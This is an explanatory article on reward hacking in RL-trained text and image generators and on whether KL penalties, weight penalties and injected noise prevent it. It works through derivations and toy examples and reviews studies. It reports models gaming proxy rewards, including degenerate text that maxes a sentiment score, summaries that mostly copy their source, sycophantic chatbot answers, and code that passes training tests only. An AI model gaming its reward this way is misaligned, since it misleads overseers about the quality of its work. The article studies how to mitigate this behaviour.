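# Weight decay, KL penalties and injected noise as constraints against reward hacking

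## Reward hacking and why a generator is held near its pretrained model

A generator is a model that produces outputs such as text, images or video. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of human-made examples. Developers then adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs score higher. They often do this with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades the model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call a generator trained this way a policy.

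The true reward measures what the designers want, such as faithful summaries or pictures that people like. Nobody can collect human verdicts on millions of training samples, so training maximises a stand-in called the proxy reward. This may be a reward model (a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer), a rule, a suite of software tests or another AI model acting as judge. All of these score some outputs wrongly. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward by exploiting those errors, so that the true reward stalls or falls.

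The usual remedy for reward hacking is to keep the generator near the model it started from. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and either penalise movement away from it or add random noise to the training updates. It is easy to show that either method changes the outcome of training, but harder to show that it prevents reward hacking.

### Reward hacking in text and in images

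In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment, the proxy was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. With nothing keeping it near the pretrained model, the model stopped writing coherent English and gave passage after passage almost the same continuation, "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated these continuations 99.97% positive.

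Some reward hacking is harder to spot than gibberish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert attributes the fault to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards while the offline benchmark results still looked good.

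Image generators also show signs of reward hacking. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, noted repeated objects and stray text in the backgrounds of pictures from earlier reward-trained models, and suspected reward hacking. They also found that training on a single reward gave over-saturated colours. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same colours, along with duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, when they trained the image model Janus-Pro on HPS, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with such defects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs (53%), so the reward did almost nothing to discourage the defects. Newer systems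 still have the problem. An audit of 205 failures in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found garbled lettering that no prompt had requested, and a drift toward cinematic photorealism where the prompt had named another style.

### The case for staying close, and its price

A learned proxy is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues collected human judgements on text from the pretrained model, fitted a reward model to them, and then used it to grade a policy whose outputs were growing steadily less like that text. A hand-written rule has a similar weakness, because its author had ordinary outputs in mind.

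Optimisation makes this worse. An output's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and training favours a high score whichever part it comes from. The errors tend to be modest on ordinary outputs, because the reward model had data there. They can be enormous on strange outputs, which far outnumber sensible ones. A hard enough search for the highest score therefore tends to end among outputs whose score is mostly error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which hacking grows worse as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data.

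If the proxy is informative near the reference model and unreliable far away, a generator that stays near should turn most of its gains in proxy reward into real gains. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. It requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and it counts a generator as reward hacking only if it ends with less true reward than that base policy had. This definition is stricter than the one most experimenters use. It excludes a generator that gains a lot of true reward and then loses half of that gain, although most experimenters would still want to explain the loss.

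However, a proxy that correlates with the true reward near the start can still be hacked. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared proxy and true rewards for agents in four simulated environments. As the argument predicts, the correlation was lower for trained agents than for early checkpoints, but reward hacking happened even though the correlation was still high. Only one environment had a negative correlation.

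The pretrained model does not yet do what its designers want, so it has to change, and a penalty for moving away from it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In the sentiment experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, policies that were allowed to move further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

Keeping a model close to its pretrained version also doesn't ensure that training moves it in a good direction. During the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. The researchers had told their labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

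### Measuring the distance

The common measure of how far a generator has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained generator produces output y, and ρ(y) the probability that the reference model does. Then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/ρ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words: take the outputs that the trained generator produces, work out for each how many times likelier it has become, and average the logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, treats as a convenient misnomer. Swapping the two models generally changes the number.

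Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with flattery and training raises this to 50%, leaving everything else about the answers alone. The flattering answers have become 50 times likelier, and the rest have shrunk from 99% to 50%:

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats (the two terms add to 1.614 before rounding).

If training raises flattery to 100%, only one term remains, and the KL divergence is ln(100) ≈ 4.61 nats. Making any behaviour of probability p certain requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p). Because this minimum grows logarithmically, even large shifts require fairly little divergence. Ten nats is enough for the generator to always do something that the reference model did once in 22,000 outputs. A behaviour that the reference model never shows would make the divergence infinite, so a generator under a KL penalty cannot learn it.

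The measure is lopsided in another way, because it heavily penalizes producing what the reference model rarely produced but only lightly penalizes dropping what it often produced. If a generator stops producing outputs that made up half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the measure is only ln(2), or 0.69 nats.

### Weights, outputs and updates

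The L2-SP penalty on the weights adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the pretrained weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay is similar but shrinks the weights toward zero instead of toward their pretrained values.

A KL penalty acts on the outputs by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward. The weights can change a great deal as long as the output probabilities do not.

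Injected noise acts on the updates. A Langevin update adds Gaussian noise of a matched size to each gradient step, so that training moves around a region of good solutions instead of climbing to the top of one peak. That peak may be narrow and exist only because the proxy is wrong there.

Luo and colleagues used a weight penalty on an image generator and call it very similar to the KL penalty. In a Bayesian reading, both penalties express prior beliefs, and injected noise is a way of sampling from the resulting posterior. In practice, the two penalties can have different effects, since a small change in the weights may alter the outputs a lot or hardly at all.

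### From melodies to InstructGPT

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control, an existing branch of control theory, to a pretrained generator. They started with a recurrent network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs, and rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Because they regarded the rules as an incomplete account of good music, they also penalized the network for its KL divergence from a fixed copy of the pretrained one. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes were about as probable under the original model as random picks from the 38 options.

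The same researchers encountered reward hacking when generating drug-like molecules, represented as strings of letters. The model could score well by repeating the letter N or writing a long string of Cs. The researchers added penalties to the reward, but the molecules were still simple and heavy in carbon. A standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The pretrained model already made carbon very likely, so the KL term probably did little to discourage it.

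*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits a 2019 paper on dialogue by Jaques and others with the use of a copy of the initial model to regularise this kind of training. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea to large pretrained language models in the same year, with the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)],

where x is the prompt and r the reward model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is exactly β times the KL divergence. They gave several reasons for it: it encourages variety, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent while the human judges attend to style. Variety alone was not enough. When they replaced the KL term with a plain bonus for randomness, the model still wrote gibberish.

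In the experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, β was 0.03, and the reward model was scaled so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. Making a behaviour found in 1% of those outputs universal therefore incurred a penalty of 0.03 × 4.61, or about 0.14. Any trick that raised the reward by more than about a seventh of a standard deviation would increase the objective despite the penalty.

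In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarisers with different values of the penalty coefficient β and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Under light optimisation the summaries improved. With more optimisation they got worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. At a KL of 250 the model was ending summaries with "pls halp". A strong penalty kept the policy from reaching the point where summaries got worse, but the results do not show whether stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well.

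By 2022 OpenAI was using the penalty in a product, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes applying it at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Training had lowered performance on some public benchmarks, and the researchers tried to fix this with a larger β. The reward fell significantly, and scores on two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the updates worked better. Lambert's textbook describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in this kind of training as of 2026.

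### What would count as prevention

In a hypothetical unconstrained run, the true reward rises to 3 when the proxy reward is at 4, then falls to 2 as the proxy reward reaches 5. A second run, with a penalty, finishes at a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 3. Its final generator is better, but stopping the first run early would have produced an equally good one, so the penalty has limited how far training went. If the second run instead takes twice as many steps to reach that point and then declines along the same path, the penalty has delayed the hacking.

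The best evidence that a method prevents reward hacking is a higher true reward at the same proxy reward, which in this example means more than 3 at a proxy reward of 4. A higher true reward after the same amount of training is weaker evidence, because stopping early might achieve the same result. It still matters in practice, because developers cannot see the true reward and do not know when to stop. *RLHF Deciphered* notes that researchers also often compare methods at a fixed KL distance. This is a fair way to measure how much reward a method gains for a given divergence, but it is poorly suited to comparing a KL penalty with a weight penalty, because only the KL penalty targets KL distance.

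All of this depends on judging the true reward by a measure that training did not optimise. Testing on new prompts is not enough, because the proxy reward can rise on them even when the proxy is a poor measure of the true reward. Lambert's lecture calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The lecture describes how Anthropic addressed the problem by splitting its preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, optimising against one and scoring with both. This method catches quirks of a single reward model but not a bias that runs through all the data.

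Ziegler and colleagues ran into such a bias. Their best summariser of Reddit posts beat human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons, largely by copying. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the post. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a shortcut. The same pool of labellers had supplied the training data and judged the results. The InstructGPT researchers guarded against this by adding judges who had produced no training data, and found that their preferences were similar to those of the training labellers.

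Other experiments use a stronger automatic judge, such as a "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward. For code, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack when it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a better test suite not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades answers with a panel of three frontier models and accepts a point only if all three agree. That paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth, which seems right because the models agree with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another.

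Choosing a measure is even harder for images. When Hong and colleagues trained on one reward, scores of other kinds often fell, which is good evidence of hacking. Yet the HPS-trained model improved overall on WISE, a separate benchmark, scoring 0.359 against the original's 0.278 despite its defects. Some common metrics also favour pictures with those defects. Of the 202 pairs, a widely used aesthetic score rated the clean picture higher in only 84, and an image-quality metric called MANIQA did so in only 80, where chance would give 101. Neither metric was used in the HPS training, but either could still rate a hacked generator as an improvement.

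## How weight decay, Gaussian priors, KL penalties and Langevin noise are related

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief given evidence. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities before the evidence is considered. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Weight penalties, KL penalties and injected noise all fit this description, with the pretrained model supplying the prior and the reward standing in for the evidence. The methods differ in whether the prior covers the generator's weights or its outputs, and in whether training searches for the most probable point of the posterior or draws samples from the whole of it. Both differences affect reward hacking.

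### From a Gaussian prior to a weight penalty

A Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights θ₀, with variance s² for each weight, has the density

p(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2s²)),

where ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Let R(θ) be the average proxy reward of a generator with weights θ, and let exp(R(θ)/β) stand in for the evidence, so that a smaller β makes each unit of reward count for more. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, and its logarithm is

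R(θ)/β − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2s²) + constant.

Multiplying by β does not move the maximum, so the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

R(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖², with λ = β/(2s²).

A Gaussian prior centred on the model's starting weights gives the L2-SP penalty, the kind of penalty Luo and colleagues applied to an image generator in Reward-Instruct. A narrower prior gives a stronger penalty. Centring the prior on zero instead gives the ordinary L2 penalty, λ‖θ‖².

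The Bayesian reading is more natural in ordinary supervised training. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) gave L2-SP its name and interpreted the penalty as the logarithm of a prior. Its models were image classifiers, so the likelihood was the probability they assigned to the correct labels. Using exp(R/β) as a likelihood is a modelling choice, because a reward is not the probability of anything observed.

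Their experiments show how much the centre of the prior matters. They took a scene-recognition network trained on Places 365 and retrained it on a smaller set of indoor scenes. With an L2 penalty toward zero, the network reached 79.6% accuracy on the new task and lost 24.1 points on the old one. With L2-SP, it reached 84.2% and lost only 5.3 points. The three other transfers they tried showed the same pattern. Ordinary weight decay is therefore a poor way to keep a generator near its pretrained state.

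Li and colleagues also worked out where an L2-SP penalty stops, under assumptions that they call highly simplifying. Suppose the reward has a peak at θ* and falls away from it like a parabola with curvature h along some direction. The best compromise in that direction is

(hθ* + 2λθ₀)/(h + 2λ).

The weights stop halfway to the peak if h equals 2λ, and go 98% of the way if h is 100λ. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the sharpest peaks, which is a problem if those peaks exist only because of errors in the proxy.

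### What AdamW does instead

Weight decay began as a change to the update and not as a penalty:

θ ← (1 − κ)θ − η∇f(θ),

where f is the training loss, η is the learning rate (the step size) and κ is the fraction of each weight that the step removes. Adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss adds 2λθ to its gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent subtracts an extra 2ηλθ. The two methods coincide when κ = 2ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that no such match exists for optimisers that rescale the gradient by a different factor for each weight. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) counts gradient descent with momentum among the exceptions too.

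Adam, a very common optimiser, is of this kind. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the L2 term is part of the gradient, Adam divides that too. If two weights are equal but one has typical gradients of 10 and the other 0.1, the penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times faster. AdamW, proposed by Loshchilov and Hutter, keeps the shrinkage out of the division, so both weights lose the same fraction at each step. In their image-classification tests, AdamW's error on new images was 15% lower than that of Adam with an L2 penalty.

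AdamW does not correspond to a simple Gaussian prior. If Adam's divisors dᵢ were fixed, AdamW would be equivalent to a penalty proportional to Σ dᵢθᵢ², and so to a Gaussian prior that is narrower for weights with large gradients, but the divisors change at every step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) finds that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight. This cap corresponds to a flat prior inside a box. Loshchilov and Hutter discuss a Gaussian interpretation, due to Aitchison, in which training tracks an optimum that moves as the other weights change. The Gaussian describes how that optimum drifts from one step to the next.

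Weight decay in a standard training set-up neither imposes a Gaussian prior nor pulls the weights toward the pretrained model. Replacing θ with θ − θ₀ in the decay step would pull them toward the pretrained weights θ₀, but the implied prior still wouldn't be Gaussian.

### The KL penalty and the reward-tilted distribution

The KL penalty involves a prior over outputs. For a single prompt, training with it tries to maximise

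Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)],

where r is the proxy reward, π the trained generator and ρ the reference model. Suppose that π could be any distribution at all. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution, which uses a Lagrange multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

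r(y) − β(log[π(y)/ρ(y)] + 1) + μ = 0.

Rearranged, log π(y) equals log ρ(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Exponentiating and rescaling gives

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the reward-tilted distribution. It keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Tilting changes the odds between two outputs according to only the difference in their rewards. If one output scores Δ more than another, tilting multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δ/β). At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, a trick found in 1% of the reference model's outputs appears in roughly half of all outputs if it adds 0.14 to their reward, and in 99% if it adds 0.28. An advantage of 1, which is one standard deviation of their reward, multiplies the odds by about 3 ×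 10¹⁴. These figures describe the optimum of the objective. A run that stops early may not reach it, but a more capable optimiser will come closer.

Substituting π* back into the objective gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

E[r] − β·KL(π‖ρ) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π, so maximising the reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the trained generator to the tilted distribution π*. If a real network cannot represent π* exactly, the trained generator may cover only part of it, because the KL divergence in this direction penalises omissions only lightly.

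### The reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that KL-penalized RL should be understood this way. They define a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for an output y with probability exp(r(y)), which works if the reward is never positive. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, "yes" means inoffensive. Conditioning the pretrained model on "yes" gives a distribution proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)), which is the tilted distribution for β = 1. Other values of β weight the evidence differently, so at β = 0.5 it counts twice.

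Without the KL penalty, the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output, or shares it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that even a perfect reward would cause it. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task like summarisation, where one good answer might seem enough, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often a poor one.

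They also argue against treating the method as reinforcement learning. Reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term. Generative distributional control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the KL-penalised method. They conclude that the method works because it matches a target distribution.

In the Bayesian reading, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the model approximates it badly. Reward hacking is the first kind of failure. If the reward model overrates an output, π* gives that output too much probability, and approximating π* more closely leads to more hacking. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β and does not explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the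 square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments at Anthropic.

Some researchers have based safety arguments on the Bayesian reading. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list training with a KL penalty alongside prompting as a way to condition a pretrained model. They hope the model will keep predicting what some text would look like in a world where a certain condition holds, rather than become an agent pursuing a score. They are unsure whether this describes models trained on human feedback.

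*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is less favourable to the penalty. In its analysis, maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL term only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The formula for π* is consistent with both views. For any β above zero, every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability, so the collapse is never complete. But with β at 0.03 and a reward gap of one standard deviation, the probability left on the lower-reward output is far too small to notice.

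### Adding noise to the updates

Maximising a posterior over weights finds its highest point, even if that point is on a narrow spike that holds little of the probability. Sampling also accounts for how broad each region is.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed how to turn ordinary training into sampling by adding noise. Their update takes a small step along the gradient of the log-posterior and then adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size ε. For the posterior used here, the update is

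θ ← θ + (ε/2)[∇R(θ)/β − (θ − θ₀)/s²] + √ε·ξ,

where ξ is a fresh set of standard Gaussian random numbers at each step. The first term in the brackets pushes toward higher reward and the second pulls back toward the pretrained weights.

Giving the noise a standard deviation of √ε keeps its total effect in proportion to the gradient's as the steps get smaller. Over 1/ε steps, the gradient terms add up to about half the gradient, while the random terms partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise had a standard deviation of ε, its total effect would vanish as the steps got smaller, leaving ordinary gradient ascent. If its size did not shrink with ε, it would overwhelm the gradient.

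Many models following this update from different starting points form a cloud with density p(θ), which settles when two flows cancel. The gradient terms move the cloud toward higher posterior density at a rate of ½p∇log p*, where p* is the posterior. The noise spreads it from crowded regions to sparse ones at a rate of ½∇p. These flows cancel exactly when ∇log p = ∇log p*, which means the cloud matches the posterior. With no reward, the variance of each weight can be calculated exactly even for finite steps. It settles at s²/(1 − ε/(4s²)), which is 2.6% too large for s = 1 and ε = 0.1 and approaches s² as ε shrinks.

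The distribution it samples is the Gaussian prior multiplied by exp(R(θ)/β) and rescaled. This is a reward-tilted distribution again, with weights in place of outputs, so the derivation for the KL penalty carries over unchanged. Among all distributions q over weights, it is the one that maximises

E[R(θ)] − β·KL(q‖N(θ₀, s²I)),

where the average runs over weights from q, and N(θ₀, s²I) is the Gaussian prior. Marion, Korba and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Diffusion*, describe the same connection in a more general form, in which Langevin dynamics performs gradient descent on a KL divergence in the space of distributions.

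Without the noise, the update is gradient ascent on R(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖², with λ = β/(2s²) as before. If q is a Gaussian of fixed width centred on μ, its KL divergence from the prior is ‖μ − θ₀‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, so the KL term, which is β times this divergence, reduces to the L2-SP penalty up to a constant. With noise, q can widen where the reward is flat, and a narrow q has a larger KL penalty than a broad one.

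In practice the match is approximate. R(θ) is an average over the generator's outputs, so training estimates its gradient from samples, and the estimate is noisy. Welling and Teh show that the variance of this noise is proportional to ε², while that of the injected noise is proportional to ε. The algorithm therefore behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient ascent early in training, while the steps are large. It becomes a sampler only as the steps shrink, and they must shrink slowly enough for the weights to reach distant regions. An optimiser that multiplies the gradients by fixed factors must multiply the variance of the injected noise by the same factors.

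Welling and Teh tested the algorithm on small problems. One had two parameters and a posterior with two peaks, which the algorithm reproduced accurately in 10,000 passes over 100 data points. Another was a logistic regression with 123 input features. They estimate that the algorithm needs about one pass over the data to cross the posterior, but the estimate relies on local curvature, so it does not apply to jumps between distant peaks. These results do not guarantee that a network with billions of weights will converge to its posterior within a normal training run.

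### A distance in weights is not a distance in outputs

Langevin noise controls the KL divergence between distributions over weights, while the KL penalty in language model training compares distributions over outputs. A bound on one does not give the same bound on the other.

There is a partial connection between divergence in weights and divergence in outputs. If we draw weights from the posterior and then draw an output from the generator with those weights, the resulting mixture of outputs diverges from the corresponding mixture under the prior by at most as much as the posterior over weights diverges from the prior. But the mixture under the prior comes from generators with randomly disturbed weights. Unless s is small, those generators may write or draw much worse than the pretrained model, and staying close to them does not protect against reward hacking.

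The connection is exact for an image generator that turns each latent, a random input vector, into one picture. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, keep such a generator frozen and tilt the distribution of its latents by the reward of the resulting pictures. The pictures then follow exactly the reward-tilted output distribution, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all latents that produce the same picture by the same factor. Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, use Langevin updates to sample from a tilted distribution of this sort. A setting of the weights, by contrast, produces a range of outputs, so tilting the distribution of weights by average reward cannot single out the good outputs.

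For small changes in the weights, the output KL has a simple approximation. Let Δ be the change and p_θ(y) the probability of output y. The divergence KL(p_θ‖p_θ₊Δ) is the average of log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₊Δ(y) over outputs from p_θ. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) expands the second logarithm to second order in Δ. The first-order term averages to zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. What remains is

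KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of −∇² log p_θ(y). It records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each combination of weights. To this order, swapping the two models makes no difference. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) treats F as defining a distance between nearby models, equal to the square root of twice the KL divergence.

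An L2-SP penalty λ‖Δ‖² matches a KL penalty (β/2)ΔᵀFΔ only if F is a multiple of the identity matrix, which would mean that all weights affect the outputs equally and independently. Real networks don't meet this condition. For example, some layers are followed by a normalisation step that cancels any change in the overall scale of their weights. Doubling all the weights in such a layer doesn't change the outputs, but L2-SP penalises it heavily. Sensitivity also depends on how spread out the outputs are, as *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) illustrates with a Gaussian. Shifting a Gaussian by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats if its standard deviation is 1, and 50 nats if it is 0.1. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) makes the general point that the distance between distributions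 is a better measure than the distance between parameters.

The obvious fix is to weight each squared change by its Fisher value. Li and colleagues tried this with the diagonal of F, an approximation that ignores interactions between weights. Accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed, but the loss of accuracy on the old tasks shrank by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, much less than the gain from moving the centre of the penalty from zero to θ₀.

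Measurements of forgetting give some idea of which distance matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained models on new tasks and tested what predicted how much they forgot old ones. In a toy problem with handwritten digits, the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and trained models explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a Fisher-weighted measure of the weight change and 34% for its plain size. In language models the KL divergence explained 71%, so the 0.96 that Lambert's textbook repeats is the toy result. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link across its own models and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, and cases where a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. *RL's Razor* studied forgetting rather than reward hacking, and measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. Even so,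 its results give little reason to expect that limiting the weights will limit behaviour.

### A generator with one weight

Suppose a generator outputs a single number y, drawn from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. The proxy reward is y, so training pushes m upward without limit. The true reward is y − y²/4, whose average is m − (m² + 1)/4. The average is −0.25 for the reference model (m = 0), peaks at 0.75 when m = 2, and falls back to −0.25 when m = 4.

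The KL divergence from the reference is m²/2. With β = 0.5, the penalised objective is m − m²/4, which is highest at m = 2. Suppose the generator has one weight, θ, with m = θ and θ₀ = 0. An L2-SP penalty with λ = 0.25 gives the objective θ − θ²/4, which is also highest at θ = 2. The two penalties are identical here because F = 1.

If we now rewire the generator so that m = 10θ, it can still produce exactly the same outputs, and the KL penalty still stops it at m = 2. But the L2-SP objective becomes 10θ − θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 20, where m = 200 and the KL divergence is 20,000 nats. Langevin noise with the same prior does no better. Since λ = β/(2s²), the matching prior has s = 1, and the sampled weights follow a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on θ = 20.

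| Constraint (β = 0.5, λ = 0.25, s = 1) | m = θ: mean output | m = θ: true reward | m = 10θ: mean output | m = 10θ: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on outputs | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| L2-SP penalty | 2 | 0.75 | 200 | about −9,800 |
| Langevin noise in the weights | 2 on average | 0.50 | 200 on average | about −9,825 |

The noise even lowers the true reward a little, because it scatters m around its average and the true reward penalises extreme outputs.

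Raising λ to 25 would repair the L2-SP penalty for a single weight by bringing m back to 2, but it fails with two weights. Suppose the generator produces two such numbers, one with m = θ₁ and the other with m = 10θ₂, and earns the reward for both. At λ = 0.25, the means stop at 2 and 200. At λ = 25, they stop at 0.02 and 2, so the first has hardly moved. The second mean is a hundred times the first for any λ, so no single value brings both to 2.

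The KL penalty works here only because β is well chosen. At β = 0.25 training stops at m = 4, where the gain in true reward has disappeared, and at β = 0.1 it stops at m = 10, where the true reward is about −15. In this example the penalty only limits how far training goes. True and proxy reward both depend only on m, so the penalty gives no more true reward for a given proxy reward than unpenalised training does, and stopping an unpenalised run at m = 2 would produce the same generator.

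### Sharp peaks and flat regions

Noise makes a real difference when one reward peak is much narrower than its alternatives. Suppose the weights can lie in a flat region of width 1, where the reward is 0, or on a spike of width 0.01, where the reward is H. Let the prior density be the same in both places and let β = 1. The probability of each region is proportional to its width times exp(reward), so the sampler is on the spike with probability

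0.01e^H/(1 + 0.01e^H).

The posterior probability of the spike is 17% for H = 3, 60% for H = 5 and 97% for H = 8. It reaches 50% at H = ln(100) ≈ 4.61. Maximising the same posterior without noise selects the spike for any H above 0, however narrow the spike is.

If the spike is a hack and the flat region contains the honest solutions, noise protects against small errors in the proxy but not against large ones. The sampler spends equal time in the two regions when the spike's reward advantage is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their widths. For a ratio of 100, lowering β to 0.03 reduces that advantage to 0.14. Adding dimensions raises it. A spike that is a hundred times narrower in each of ten directions has 10⁻²⁰ of the flat region's volume, and its reward advantage must exceed 46β before the sampler spends most of its time there. In a network with billions of weights, the differences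 in volume could be enormous, which is the best theoretical reason to expect noise to help.

The KL penalty on outputs also discounts rare behavior, but it measures rarity by probability under the reference model. A trick that is rare in that model's outputs can still occupy a large volume of weight space if many different changes to the network would produce it. In that case, the KL penalty would discourage the trick but the noise would not.

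Noise favours broad reward peaks over narrow ones, whether the reward is real or false. A reward model that scores flattery highly will do so across a wide range of generator weights, since a generator can flatter in many ways and with many small variations. If that region is as wide as the honest one and has the same prior density, the sampler favours it when its reward is even slightly higher. Noise would also disfavour a correct solution that depends on precise settings of many weights, just as it would a fragile hack.

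These percentages also apply only once the process has run long enough to settle. Gradient ascent that starts in the flat region has no slope to follow, so it may never reach the spike, even though the spike is the maximum. Langevin updates may also take a very long time to reach it, and after a short run the outcome depends more on where training began than on the posterior.

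## The KL penalty tested against a known true reward in 2022

The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues did not show whether stopping an unpenalised run early would work as well as a KL penalty. Testing this requires measuring the true reward repeatedly over many training runs, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of the humans in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

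### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the true reward. They produced 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a single proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

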